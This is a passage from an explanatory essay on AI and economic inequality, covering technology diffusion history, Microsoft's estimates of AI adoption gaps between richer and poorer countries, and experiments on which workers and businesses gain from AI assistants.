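The total also depends on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that physical work isn't automated, but if capable robots arrived, the electrician could lose her job too. In the model, if businesses find it hard to add computers and machinery, owners collect more of the gain, and average wages end up 9.2 per cent lower than they would have been without AI. If AI replaces many workers without making the work much cheaper, GDP is 7.2 per cent higher, but compensating the cognitive workers would use up 84 per cent of the gain.

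The model leaves out politics. In the extreme scenario, owners' income rises from 67 cents to $1.21 for every dollar that workers earn, and owners can spend some of it on lobbying. Many workers are also owners through their pensions, but these holdings are very unequal. A worker whose lost income is fully replaced by a government payment still loses the leverage she had when she could threaten to strike or resign.

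### Cases that would separate the two views

The ideal test would be a country where nearly everyone could use a technology, a few people owned it, and the owners no longer needed workers, but no such country has existed. Billions of people use search engines and social networks that a handful of companies own, but most of those users still work and pay taxes, so they have kept the bargaining power that Drago and Laine expect them to lose.

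Oil states come closer, because their rulers depend less on workers. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person, and the same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. A single ruler controlled the money in each country, so narrow control can't explain the difference. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, think rulers share more when they have reason to fear a revolt. If so, Omanis did well because they could still revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such generosity would last once a ruler had AI surveillance and armed drones.

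In Norway the public owns much of the oil wealth through a fund worth more than $300,000 per person. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil, so its success may owe more to political control than to ownership. This fits a study by Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

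Oil is an imperfect comparison, because citizens can't use it to argue a court case or organise a protest, as they could with AI. A better test would be a country that gave everyone an excellent AI model while workers' share of income fell sharply. If access matters more, people there should keep winning disputes with landlords, employers and officials. If ownership matters more, their threats to strike or stop paying tax would worry fewer people even as their AI tools improved every year, and a government that cut their benefits might never have to restore them.

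## How quickly earlier technologies reached poorer people

Kurzweil claims that new technology reaches poorer people sooner and sooner. Two centuries of records, on technologies from cotton spindles to mobile networks, largely support him on how soon a technology arrives in a country, but much less on how much people there go on to use it.

### The S-shaped curve

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches published a study of how American farmers adopted hybrid corn seed. In each state a few farmers tried it first, then most of the others switched within several years, and the last ones switched slowly. On a graph, the share of land planted with the new seed forms a stretched S. Many other technologies have followed a similar path, according to the *World Intellectual Property Report* (2026) from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Adoption is slow at first because people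 wait to see whether a technology works for their neighbours, and it slows again at the end because the few who still lack it are hard to reach or don't want it.

The usual formula for the curve is *K* / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bt*))), where *t* is time, *K* is the share of people who eventually adopt, *b* is the speed and *a* sets the timing. Suppose a richer and a poorer group both follow it with *b* at 0.5 a year and *K* at 100 per cent, but the poorer group is six years behind. When 18 per cent of the richer group have the technology, only 1 per cent of the poorer group do. Six years later the figures are 82 and 18 per cent, and six years after that they are 99 and 82. The gap grows from 17 to 64 percentage points and then shrinks back to 17, although the delay is six years throughout.

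A widening gap is therefore weak evidence that poorer people will never catch up, since the gap may be widening only because the technology is new. But the gap closes fully only if *K*, the level at which adoption stops rising, is the same for both groups. If the richer group levels off at 100 per cent and the poorer group at 60, a gap of 40 points will remain.

The curve also measures adoption as yes or no. A firm with one computer counts the same as a firm with a thousand, and a country with one telephone in each post office counts as having adopted the telephone.

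### Early arrival, light use

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured the arrival and use of 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the mule spindle of 1779 to the internet. They tracked how much of each technology a country had, such as its telephone lines or the steel it made in electric furnaces, relative to the size of its economy. The resulting curves had much the same shape everywhere, but some lay further to the right, meaning the technology arrived later (a longer adoption lag), and some lay lower, meaning the country used less of it (a lower intensity of use).

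Comin and Mestieri didn't need a record of the first telephone in each country, because they inferred the lag from how the curve bends. Leaving out the terms for income and general economic trends, their equation is:

log of use = intensity term + *ct* + *b* ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*)

Here *τ* is the year of invention, *D* is the lag, and *c* captures steady improvement in the technology. Because of the logarithm, use grows quickly just after a technology arrives and more slowly later. The logarithm rises by 0.69 between the fifth and tenth years after arrival, but by only 0.10 between the fiftieth and fifty-fifth. If telephone use is growing in two otherwise similar countries and the growth is slowing faster in one of them, that country must have started using telephones more recently.

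They first worked out the shape of each curve from countries with long records, mainly the United States, Britain and France. They then estimated the lag and intensity for every other country, and compared each country's intensity with the average for 17 "Western" countries, including Japan. They dropped about 35 per cent of the estimates because they were implausible or too imprecise.

The average adoption lag was 42 years, ranging from 130 years for spindles to 6 for the internet. The lag fell over time in both Western and non-Western countries, but faster in non-Western ones. Trend lines put the lag for a technology invented in 1820 at about 37 years in Western countries and 79 elsewhere. For one invented in 1983, they put the difference at about three years.

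Personal computers reached poorer countries far sooner after their invention than steamships had, but the gap in how many each country ended up using was wider. The average country used a technology at 47 per cent of the Western level, and the gap was larger for newer inventions. According to the trend line, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 at about 55 per cent of the Western level, and one invented in 1983 at about 24 per cent.

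Differences in adoption have a large effect on income. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, which Comin and Mestieri calculate as a 3.9-fold increase in the ratio. They put their adoption trends into a growth model in which countries differed only in adoption lags and intensity of use. The ratio in the model grew 2.95-fold, about three quarters of the real increase. Long lags caused about half of the model's divergence in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, shorter lags narrowed the income gap, but differences in intensity widened it. If the gap in intensity had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

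Comin and Mestieri don't claim to know why intensity diverged, and their model doesn't explain it. Their measure of intensity reflects anything that holds back a particular technology in a particular country, such as bad roads, scarce credit or a lobby that protects an older industry. Some of these problems would have kept a country poor anyway, so the three quarters isn't an estimate of the income that poor countries would have gained from being sent more machines. Poverty also reduces demand for machines. Comin and Mestieri allowed for this in two ways, and intensity still diverged in both.

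### Signs that the gap in use is narrowing

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a WIPO working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), extended the data to 31 technologies by adding electric cars, solar and wind power, and three generations of mobile network. It estimated an average lag of 41 years and put intensity in developing economies at 53 per cent of the level in advanced ones. The 53 per cent is probably too high because it appears to include the advanced economies in the average, as does Comin and Mestieri's 47 per cent. With those economies excluded, the same tables imply about 43 per cent rather than 53, and 36 per cent rather than 47.

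The table gives some of the estimates from Fink and colleagues. Intensity is again an average over all countries, with advanced economies set at 100.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag (years) | Intensity of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 74 |
| Telephone lines | 1876 | 51 | 28 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 43 |
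| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44 |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 | 135 |

WIPO concludes that the gap in intensity of use widened until well into the twentieth century and is now narrowing. If that is right, Kurzweil's optimism would apply to how intensively poorer countries use technologies as well as how soon they get them. But the evidence for a reversal is thin. Among technologies invented before 1990, Fink and colleagues still find a wider gap for later inventions, though it grew more slowly than Comin and Mestieri found. Their statistical evidence for a reversal comes entirely from 2G, 3G and 4G networks, for which intensity of use in developing economies is 110, 98 and 135 per cent of the level in advanced economies.

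Those three figures measure how many people live within range of a signal. A farmer whose village has a 4G mast counts even if she has never owned a phone. For mobile phones, computers and the internet, which better reflect what people have and do, intensity is still at or below half the level in advanced economies. The network estimates also come from a small sample. Only 23 of 110 countries had usable estimates for 2G, and only 15 of the 98 estimates across the three networks are for advanced economies.

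Estimates in this kind of work can change a lot with the sample of countries. Comin and Mestieri put the intensity of fertiliser use at 38 per cent, using 92 countries, while Fink and colleagues put it at 95 per cent, using 20. Wind power is better evidence for WIPO's view, because the data measure the electricity turbines generated and the average country is about level with the advanced economies. However, only 32 countries had usable estimates. WIPO also warns that some of the narrowing may reflect features of these particular technologies, such as low cost and easy scaling.

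Gaps in mobile coverage can close quickly, but the next generation of network opens them again. 3G launched in 2001 and took seven years to reach the average country in the sample, which then had the latest network for about a year before 4G appeared. 4G took only two years. But in 2023, 5G was available to 74 per cent of Europeans and 12 per cent of Africans. That gap may only reflect the early part of another S-curve, but a country that eventually catches up with every generation can still spend much of its time one behind.

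### Rich and poor households

National averages also don't show who within a country gets a technology. WIPO describes a study of 31 household appliances that reached American shops between 1923 and 1996. In the middle of the century, a product such as a washing machine could take more than a decade to spread from a few homes to nearly all of them. By the 1980s, microwave ovens and personal computers took about half as long. This was partly because families had become richer, so the faster spread doesn't show that appliances were reaching people who had stayed poor.

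Health surveys in poorer countries are more useful here, because they rank households by wealth and repeat the same questions over many years. Cesar Victora, a Brazilian epidemiologist, and his colleagues proposed the "inverse equity hypothesis", that a new health service which isn't designed with the poor in mind will reach richer people first, so inequality grows before it shrinks. In the original statement, quoted in *Building capacity for health equity analysis in the WHO South-East Asia Region*, the gap closes when poorer people get more access and the rich have little left to gain.

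In *The Inverse Equity Hypothesis*, Victora, Joseph and colleagues (2017) tested whether new health services reach rich people before poor people. They used 286 surveys from 89 low- and middle-income countries to compare the share of births that took place in a clinic or hospital. The gap between rich and poor was widest in countries where this share was about half. The richest fifth was well ahead of everyone else where the share was low, but where it was 60 per cent or more, most people had caught up and the poorest fifth lagged behind.

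Two S-curves with a delay between them would produce roughly this pattern. It is also partly arithmetic, because there can be no gap when nobody has a service or when everybody does. The result is little help in predicting how long the poorest will wait, and some countries may never get past the middle of the curve.

In Ethiopia, the share of births that took place in a health facility rose from 0.8 to 13.9 per cent among the poorest women and from 22.9 to 77.5 per cent among the richest between the first and latest surveys (*Levels, Trends, and Inequalities in Using Institutional Delivery Services*). Whether the gap is closing depends on how it is measured. The difference between the two groups nearly tripled, from about 22 percentage points to 64, but the ratio between their shares fell from 29 to under six. For the poorest women, the most important figure is probably the 86 per cent of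 births that still took place outside a health facility.

How a service reaches people also affects the gap. *Delivery channels and socioeconomic inequalities in coverage* (Leventhal, Crochemore-Silva and colleagues, 2021) compared coverage of 20 health measures in up to 36 countries. The median estimated gap between the richest and poorest ends of the population was 49 percentage points for clean cooking fuel, which requires changes to the home, and 47 for births in a health facility. It was 12 for polio vaccination and 9 for a simple treatment for diarrhoea, both of which health workers can bring to a village.

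Clean fuel was still rare in most of these countries, so its large gap might only reflect an early stage of adoption. But that can't explain why the gap was almost four times as large for facility births as for vaccination, since both had median coverage above 70 per cent. Vaccinators can travel to families, whereas a mother in labour has to get to the clinic.

Governments can also speed up the later part of the curve. *Coverage and equity in reproductive and maternal health interventions in Brazil* covers 1986 to 2013, when the country built up a public health service. The share of pregnant women with at least four check-ups rose by about two percentage points a year among the poorest fifth and hardly at all among the richest. Most other gaps between rich and poor narrowed too. The richest women had less room to improve, and Brazil changed in many other ways over those 27 years, so the health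 service doesn't account for all of the narrowing. Even so, the contrast with Ethiopia suggests that how long poorer people wait depends heavily on what governments do.

Information can spread unequally even when it costs almost nothing. In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge* (1970), Tichenor, Donohue and Olien of the University of Minnesota proposed the "knowledge gap hypothesis", the idea that when the media report more on a subject, educated people learn about it faster than others do. Evidence from studies of how news spreads, trends over time, a field experiment and a newspaper strike all fitted the hypothesis. The strike was a useful test of the reverse prediction, that less news should narrow the gap.

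Tichenor and colleagues thought that whether the gap later closes may depend partly on how intense the publicity is. The difficulty of the subject probably matters too. Almost everyone can eventually learn that a new vaccine exists, so the educated lose their lead on that fact, but they can keep learning about how the vaccine works.

### Power lines and phone masts

Rural electricity is the classic case of a technology that the market was slow to spread. American power companies connected the towns long before most farms because a mile of line reached more customers in town. In a made-up example, a mile of line costs $1,500 and passes 50 houses in a town or three farms in the countryside, which works out to $30 a house or $500 a farm. Halving the price of the line lowers these costs to $15 and $250, so a company would still rather build in town.

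From the mid-1930s the federal government offered cheap loans, mostly to cooperatives owned by farmers, and most of the remaining farms had electricity within about twenty years. Because these were loans, the farmers paid for much of the work themselves, which suggests many would have bought electricity earlier if someone had been willing to finance the lines. Falling prices might eventually have brought them electricity without public help, but farm families would have spent more years pumping water by hand while nearby towns had electric light.

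Mobile phones were easier to roll out because one mast can serve every village within range, without a wire to each house. They took an average of 14 years to reach a country, compared with 51 for landlines. Many poorer countries never finished their landline networks and went straight to mobile. Companies could then sell other services over the same network, such as M-Pesa, which lets Kenyans send money by phone.

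Mobile phones support Kurzweil's argument, but they are a favourable case. They were cheap, useful from the first day and easy to learn, and they didn't need the most expensive part of the landline system. Even so, they are still much less common in poorer countries than in richer ones.

### What AI has in common with them

WIPO's review of the research finds that technologies spread faster when they are cheap for what they offer, work with existing infrastructure and require little training. A farmer can use a new fertiliser without knowing any chemistry, while a factory that buys robots needs staff who can program and repair them. Regulation can matter as much as wealth. Genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80 per cent of the cotton land in the United States but only five in South Africa, partly because South Africa approved it more quickly.

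A basic chatbot has most of these advantages. It runs on phones and internet connections that already exist, many versions are free, and people can use it in ordinary language. People in almost every country had tried ChatGPT within days of its release in 2022. By contrast, electric cars, which need charging stations and stronger power grids, had an average lag of 37 years.

The advantages shrink for people who are offline or whose language the system handles badly. Africa's internet also depends on vulnerable undersea cables, and a service that runs in a distant data centre stops working when the connection fails. More demanding uses of AI resemble the robots more than the fertiliser. A hospital that wants an AI agent to manage its appointments needs digital records and people to connect the agent to them and notice its mistakes. Earlier technologies with similar requirements arrived early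 but were then little used.

AI also differs from hospital births in that its use has no upper limit, which makes the record in health care less reassuring. Coverage of births can't rise above 100 per cent, so poorer families could catch up once rich ones got there. A company that already gives every employee an AI agent can give each of them ten more, so its lead over a small shop with one agent can keep growing after both have adopted the technology.

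## How AI is spreading between countries and income groups

Microsoft estimates that by June 2026, 18.8 per cent of the world's people aged 15 to 64 were using generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code (Infobae, *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar*, 2026). The share was 28.8 per cent in the Global North (richer countries) and 16.2 per cent in the Global South (poorer countries).

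Microsoft bases its estimates of AI use on anonymous records of what people do on its own products, adjusted for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. A person who tried a chatbot once in three months counts as much as someone who works with one all day. The estimates therefore measure how many people use AI at all, not how good their tools are or how much they use them.

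The series began with the first half of 2025. The table combines Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with the latest quarter's figures from Key4biz's *L'Italia al 26° posto per l'uso dell'AI generativa secondo Microsoft*.

| Period | Global North (%) | Global South (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 |
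| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

### Two readings of the same figures

The gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries grew by 2.8 percentage points in about a year, but use grew by roughly a quarter in both groups, so the ratio between them hardly changed. The same data can therefore be used to argue that AI is leaving poorer countries behind or that they will catch up.

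The choice of measure also changes which countries seem to be doing well. The ten countries that gained the most percentage points in the second half of 2025 were all rich. But when Microsoft ranked countries by percentage growth since June 2025, the top 15 included Thailand, Mongolia, Laos, Kyrgyzstan and Cambodia. Thailand's use had grown by 36 per cent but was still only 13.4 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to VietNamNet's *Việt Nam đứng sau một nước Đông Nam Á*.

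Microsoft estimates that more than two thirds of AI users live in the Global South, as do about seven in ten of the people who started using AI in the latest quarter. These shares are high because about four fifths of the world's working-age people live there, which is also why the world's average rate of use is so close to the South's. Still, five in six working-age people in the South don't use AI.

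Some widening of the gap is normal this early on an S-shaped adoption curve. The curve also allows a rough test of whether the South's delay is growing. If the delay is constant, the odds of using AI (users divided by non-users) in the North stay a fixed multiple of the odds in the South. In early 2025 the odds were 0.297 in the North and 0.151 in the South, a multiple of 1.97. If that multiple had held, use in the South would have reached 17.0 per cent by the time the North reached 28.8 per cent. Microsoft's estimate for the South is slightly lower, at 16.2 per cent.

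So a constant delay would account for about 2 of the 2.8 points by which the gap widened. If both groups are on the same curve and will end up at the same level, the other 0.8 points suggest that the South slipped slightly further behind. One year of estimates is weak evidence, and an error of one point in either group's figure would change this conclusion.

The South would take about three years to reach the North's present level if it kept moving along the curve at its recent speed, or almost four if it kept adding 0.8 points a quarter. Either delay is far longer than the roughly four months by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

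### Connections, skills and languages

Microsoft attributes the gap between the Global North and South mainly to problems that are older than AI. About 98 per cent of people in the North have electricity, 90 per cent use the internet and 70 per cent have basic digital skills. In the South, the figures are 89, 66 and 48 per cent.

Dividing AI use by internet use gives an idea of how much internet access matters. In early 2026, about 31 per cent of internet users in the North used AI, compared with 23 per cent in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and its newly connected people used AI as much as those already online, its overall rate of AI use would rise from 15.4 to about 21 per cent, closing nearly half of the 12.1-point gap.

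The true effect of better connections is probably smaller. People who are still offline tend to be poorer and less educated, so fewer of them would start using AI if they got connected. Microsoft also uses internet access to calculate its estimates, which creates some of the relationship. Still, lower subscription prices don't help families without electricity.

AI companies can lower the language barrier without waiting for new power lines. Microsoft's main example is South Korea. On the country's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5, once the best model available to free users, scored 16. GPT-4o later scored 75, and GPT-5 scored 100. The share of working-age Koreans using AI rose from 25.9 per cent in early 2025 to 40.6 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the largest rise among the leading countries.

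Two other changes came at around the same time as the improvement in Korean. In April 2025, pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli became a craze on Korean social media, and many people tried ChatGPT for the first time to make them. The government also brought AI into schools, workplaces and public services. Because all this happened within months, nobody can tell from the national totals how much each change contributed.

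Korean is also an easy case, since AI developers can train on a huge amount of Korean writing. Speakers of smaller languages have more to gain but will have to wait longer. Key4biz reports that Microsoft adapted open-weight models to Chichewa, spoken in Malawi and nearby countries, and to Māori, and improved the models' test results by an average of 12 per cent. Microsoft is still working on a method for Inuktitut, an Inuit language with very little written material.

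Once a model works well in the local language, people use it in that language. In Vietnam, 89 per cent of requests to Google's Gemini are in Vietnamese, according to VietNamNet.

### Countries that do not fit the pattern

National income is a poor predictor of AI adoption in some countries. Vietnam's adoption rate had reached 27.9 per cent by the second quarter of 2026, less than three percentage points behind Finland's. Costa Rica's was 29.7 per cent, above the average for the Global North, according to Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica*. Colombia's rate was 25.9 per cent and Brazil's was 20.2 per cent. Indonesia's was 14.8 per cent, about half of Vietnam's.

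The United States develops most of the best-known models but ranked only 21st in AI use in early 2026, at 31.3 per cent. Lack of access can't be the main reason, because Americans can use nearly every public model and those models work best in English. Low trust may be part of the reason. Microsoft cites a 2025 survey in which trust in AI was about 67 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and 32 per cent in the United States. The Emirates led the world in AI use, at 73.3 per cent by mid-2026. Its government appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and used AI in public services for years before ChatGPT appeared.

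Low use is therefore weak evidence of exclusion unless there are signs that people would use AI if they could. The popularity of the Chinese company DeepSeek in Africa is some evidence that price had kept people out. DeepSeek released the weights of its model in 2025 and offered a free chatbot that needed no credit card. Microsoft estimates that people in Africa use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Companies such as Huawei promoted it there, so some of its popularity may be due to marketing.

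DeepSeek also did well where law or politics kept American services out. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share at 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. Users there may have had few other choices at any price. Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek, warns that open models can extend Chinese influence, but a country that relied on Microsoft would be similarly exposed to American influence.

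### What Microsoft cannot see

The estimates come mainly from Windows computers and Microsoft products such as the Bing search engine and the Copilot chatbot, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*. They only partly cover Apple devices, and Microsoft lacked consolidated data for China, Russia and Iran. The adjustments for missing devices probably matter most in places, often poor ones, where many people go online only by phone.

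Microsoft also tracks only 19 services, according to Forsal.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja*, which notes that official Chinese statistics give a much higher rate of use than Microsoft's 16.4 per cent for early 2026. China has nearly a quarter of the working-age people outside the Global North. If Microsoft counts China in the South, a true Chinese rate of 40 per cent, for example, would raise the South's average from 15.4 to about 21 per cent and cut the gap with the North almost in half.

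The next report will cover more services, and Microsoft expects this to raise China's figure in particular, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*. The gap may then appear to narrow suddenly even if AI use has not changed. A fair comparison would need new estimates for the earlier quarters.

Microsoft's totals seem too low everywhere. Its latest estimate works out to about a billion users worldwide, but ChatGPT alone has had more than 900 million weekly users, and many people who use AI at least once in three months don't use it every week. Others use only Gemini, DeepSeek or another rival. Some ChatGPT users are younger than 15 or older than 64, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

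Researchers at the Politecnico di Milano, a technical university, estimated that in 2025 about two in three Italian internet users had used a system like ChatGPT at least once. Microsoft's figure for Italy in late 2025 was 27.8 per cent. Key4biz attributes most of the difference to the Italian estimate leaving out people who are offline, but that can't explain all of it. If nine in ten Italians are online, as in the Global North overall, two thirds of them would still be 60 per cent of the population. The Italian estimate may also include people who tried a chatbot once and never went back.

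Some worldwide figures are much higher. Exame's *IA generativa chega a 53% da população mundial em três anos* (2026) reports, citing Stanford University's AI Index, that generative AI reached about 53 per cent of the world's population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The same article puts the United States at 28.3 per cent. The two figures can't use the same measure, because the world average would then be nearly twice the rate in the United States, which ranks 24th.

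The AI Index also finds that AI use closely follows income per person, though use in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore is well above what their incomes predict. But its figures for individual countries match Microsoft's for late 2025, so it doesn't independently confirm the gap between rich and poor countries.

Errors of this size make the level of AI use very uncertain. The trend is more reliable if Microsoft misses about the same proportion of users each time. But the South's apparent slip of 0.8 points is too small to trust, because a modest shift towards services that Microsoft doesn't track, such as newer Chinese ones, would be enough to produce it.

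### Users and amounts of use

The number of AI users is growing much more slowly than the amount of work some of them give to AI. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the share of working-age people who used AI rose by about 18 per cent. On GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, finished contributions associated with AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026, nearly 28 times as many. Microsoft doesn't break this growth down by country. If most of it came from rich countries, the gap in how much people use AI could be growing rapidly while the ratio of users stays at 1.8.

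Heavy use is not yet normal even in large organisations. Exame reports that 88 per cent of organisations in one survey used AI, up from 78 per cent in 2024, but the share using agents was still below 10 per cent in most business functions. Companies in poorer countries may therefore have some time before agents become standard among their foreign competitors, though it is hard to guess how much, given how quickly programmers adopted them.

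Open-weight models make AI use harder to measure. People often use them inside another company's app without knowing it, and may never be counted as users. On OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to hundreds of models, open models now process 75 per cent of the tokens, up from about a third at the end of 2025. Key4biz also reports Microsoft's warning that OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch between suppliers. OpenRouter's data leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and people who run models on their own machines.

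People in the Global South and North also use AI for different things. Microsoft sorted a sample of Copilot conversations by purpose and found that the share about teaching oneself something was 29.2 per cent larger in the Global South than worldwide, and the share about schoolwork was 32.3 per cent larger. These differences are relative, so if 10 per cent of conversations worldwide were about schoolwork, the share in the Global South would be about 13 per cent. People in the North were more likely to ask for advice or ask about shopping.

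The South's much younger population accounts for some of the difference. Its early users may also be unusually studious, and later users may ask about other things too, such as shopping. According to Key4biz, other studies of Gemini and Claude found the same pattern in low-income countries, so it isn't unique to Copilot. The sample shows what people ask for but doesn't measure how much they learn.

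A national average can also hide large differences between income groups. Suppose half of the richest fifth of a country's people use AI, and just under 8 per cent of everyone else does. The average is about 16 per cent, close to Microsoft's figure for the Global South. It would be the same if 16 per cent of every income group used AI. The first case seems more realistic, since the poorest people are the least likely to be online or to have digital skills, and many earlier services reached richer households first. In such a country, the average could rise entirely because more well-off city dwellers used AI.

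### What a delay could do to incomes

The World Bank and UNDP both see danger in slow adoption of AI by poorer countries, where about 6.8 billion people live, though they describe AI's likely effects differently. *What will AI do to global inequality*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the Bank, which calls AI "a lifeline" for these countries, with UNDP, which warns of a new era of rising inequality between countries. The Bank adds that countries should grasp the lifeline before it slips away.

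An essay from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, uses a cycling analogy to explain why even a constant delay in adopting AI could widen the income gap between countries. On a flat road, a cyclist 30 seconds behind the leader stays the same distance behind. When the leader reaches a downhill stretch and speeds up, the distance grows, although the second cyclist will reach the same slope 30 seconds later. The leader represents the richest economy, the slope represents the faster growth that very advanced AI might bring, and the 30 seconds represent the years that a poorer country takes to put AI to productive use.

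Suppose two countries both grow by 2 per cent a year, and AI then raises growth to 10 per cent, immediately in the rich country and *L* years later in the poor one. Over those *L* years, the ratio of the rich country's income to the poor country's is multiplied by (1.10/1.02)^*L*. A delay of three years raises the ratio by about 25 per cent, and a delay of ten years more than doubles it. The ratio stops growing once both countries are growing by 10 per cent.

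If average incomes start at $30,000 in the rich country and $3,000 in the poor one, and the delay is ten years, then after ten years they are about $77,800 and $3,660, and the ratio between them has risen from 10 to 21. After 20 years, they are about $201,800 and $9,490. The poor country's average income is then more than twice the roughly $4,460 it would have reached without AI, although the relative gap between the countries is about twice what it was at the start.

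The result is much worse if the poor country adopts AI but uses it lightly, as many countries did with earlier technologies. If growth there rises only to 5 per cent after the ten-year wait, average income after 20 years is about $5,960 and the ratio is 34. The ratio then keeps rising, because the poor country's income never grows as fast as the rich country's. For poor countries, a permanent difference in how much they use AI may matter more than adopting it a few years late.

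These examples assume that the poor country does no worse while it waits. It could gain from cheaper imports, or lose work that rich countries used to send it, such as answering customers' calls or writing simple software. Suppose its income stays at $3,000 for ten years and then grows by 10 per cent a year. Within three more years its people would be better off than without AI. But they would have been worse off for more than a decade, while people in the rich country more than doubled their incomes.

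## Who gains once people have access, and what education adds

Two people can get very different results from the same AI model. Some experiments have found that AI helps weaker workers and students most, which suggests that wider access should narrow gaps in skill and perhaps in pay. Others have found that it mostly helps people who are already doing well, in which case equal access could widen those gaps.

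### Beginners at work

The best-known evidence that AI narrows gaps comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support workers for a large software company that introduced an AI assistant to different workers at different times. The assistant followed each worker's chats with customers and suggested replies, which the worker could edit or ignore.

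Workers with an AI assistant solved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced solved about 30 per cent more, while the most skilled got slightly faster but the quality of their conversations fell a little. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it. The assistant had probably learned the best workers' habits and passed them on, since weaker workers began to write more like stronger ones.

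Some of this was real learning. When the software broke down, workers who had been using it still did better than they had before it arrived. But the best workers increasingly followed the suggestions, even though this made their work slightly worse. If they stop finding their own solutions, future versions of the assistant will have less to learn from.

Other call centres may not see the same gains. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI improved conversations with customers but not how well workers resolved customers' problems, and that it disrupted the work of top performers.

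People who do the same job for the same company tend to have similar schooling. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, therefore recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina with a wider range of education. The less educated group had finished high school but had either not started a further course or completed less than half of one. The more educated group had completed more than half of one.

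Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to work out the cause from a short report and reply with a solution. Some participants, chosen at random, had an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Cruces and colleagues measured the results in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores spread around their average. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher. Access to AI raised the less educated group's score by 1.242 and the more educated group's by 0.834, which cut the gap to 0.139, about a quarter of its size without AI. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly picked participant from the more educated group would outscore one from the less educated group about 65 per cent of the time without AI and 54 per cent of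 the time with it.

Unequal access would have mattered more than unequal education on this task. If only the more educated group had had AI, the gap would have been 0.548 + 0.834, or about 1.38 standard deviations, which is two and a half times the gap without AI. The less educated group would have been about 0.69 standard deviations ahead if it alone had had AI.

Participants then answered questions about the task without AI. Less educated people who had had the assistant did slightly better than those who hadn't, by 0.171 standard deviations, but they still trailed more educated people who had also had it. Participants who relied heavily on AI did well on the main task whether or not they put in much effort, but only those who also worked hard did much better on the later questions.

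The experiment probably understates the benefit of AI a little, because about 13 per cent of the people who weren't supposed to use it seem to have done so anyway. But the task took around 20 minutes and came with all the information needed to solve it, which is rarely true of problems at work.

### Small businesses in Kenya

The results were quite different when people had to decide for themselves what to do with AI's advice. Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave a business assistant based on GPT-4 to a random selection of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs in a five-month experiment. They found no clear average effect on revenue or profit. The assistant made businesses that had been doing badly perform nearly 10 per cent worse, but it may have improved the performance of those that had been doing well by more than 15 per cent.

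Both groups seem to have asked similar questions and received similar advice. The difference apparently came from which advice they followed. Suppose the assistant gives a shopkeeper with falling sales three reasonable-sounding suggestions, which are to offer a discount, advertise and add a new product. A shopkeeper who knows her costs can see that the discount would lose money on every sale, but one who doesn't might try it first.

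Even within a single occupation, studies differ on who benefits. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments with 4,867 software developers in which less experienced developers gained more from an AI coding assistant. They also cite an observational study of over 160,000 developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. Developers in the larger study chose whether to use AI, so its results may partly reflect who adopted AI and for what work.

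### Tutoring trials

Good human tutoring is one of the most effective ways to help a struggling student, but intensive tutoring often costs several thousand dollars a year. An AI tutor could in principle give every student some of the same help for almost nothing. Several large trials published in 2026 tested this and had very different results.

Google's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI ran a randomised trial in Sierra Leone, described in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes at 12 schools. In a randomly chosen half of the classes, teachers used Google's Gemini in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced a topic, students worked on it in pairs with Gemini, and the class then discussed it together. Gemini mostly asked questions and gave hints instead of answers.

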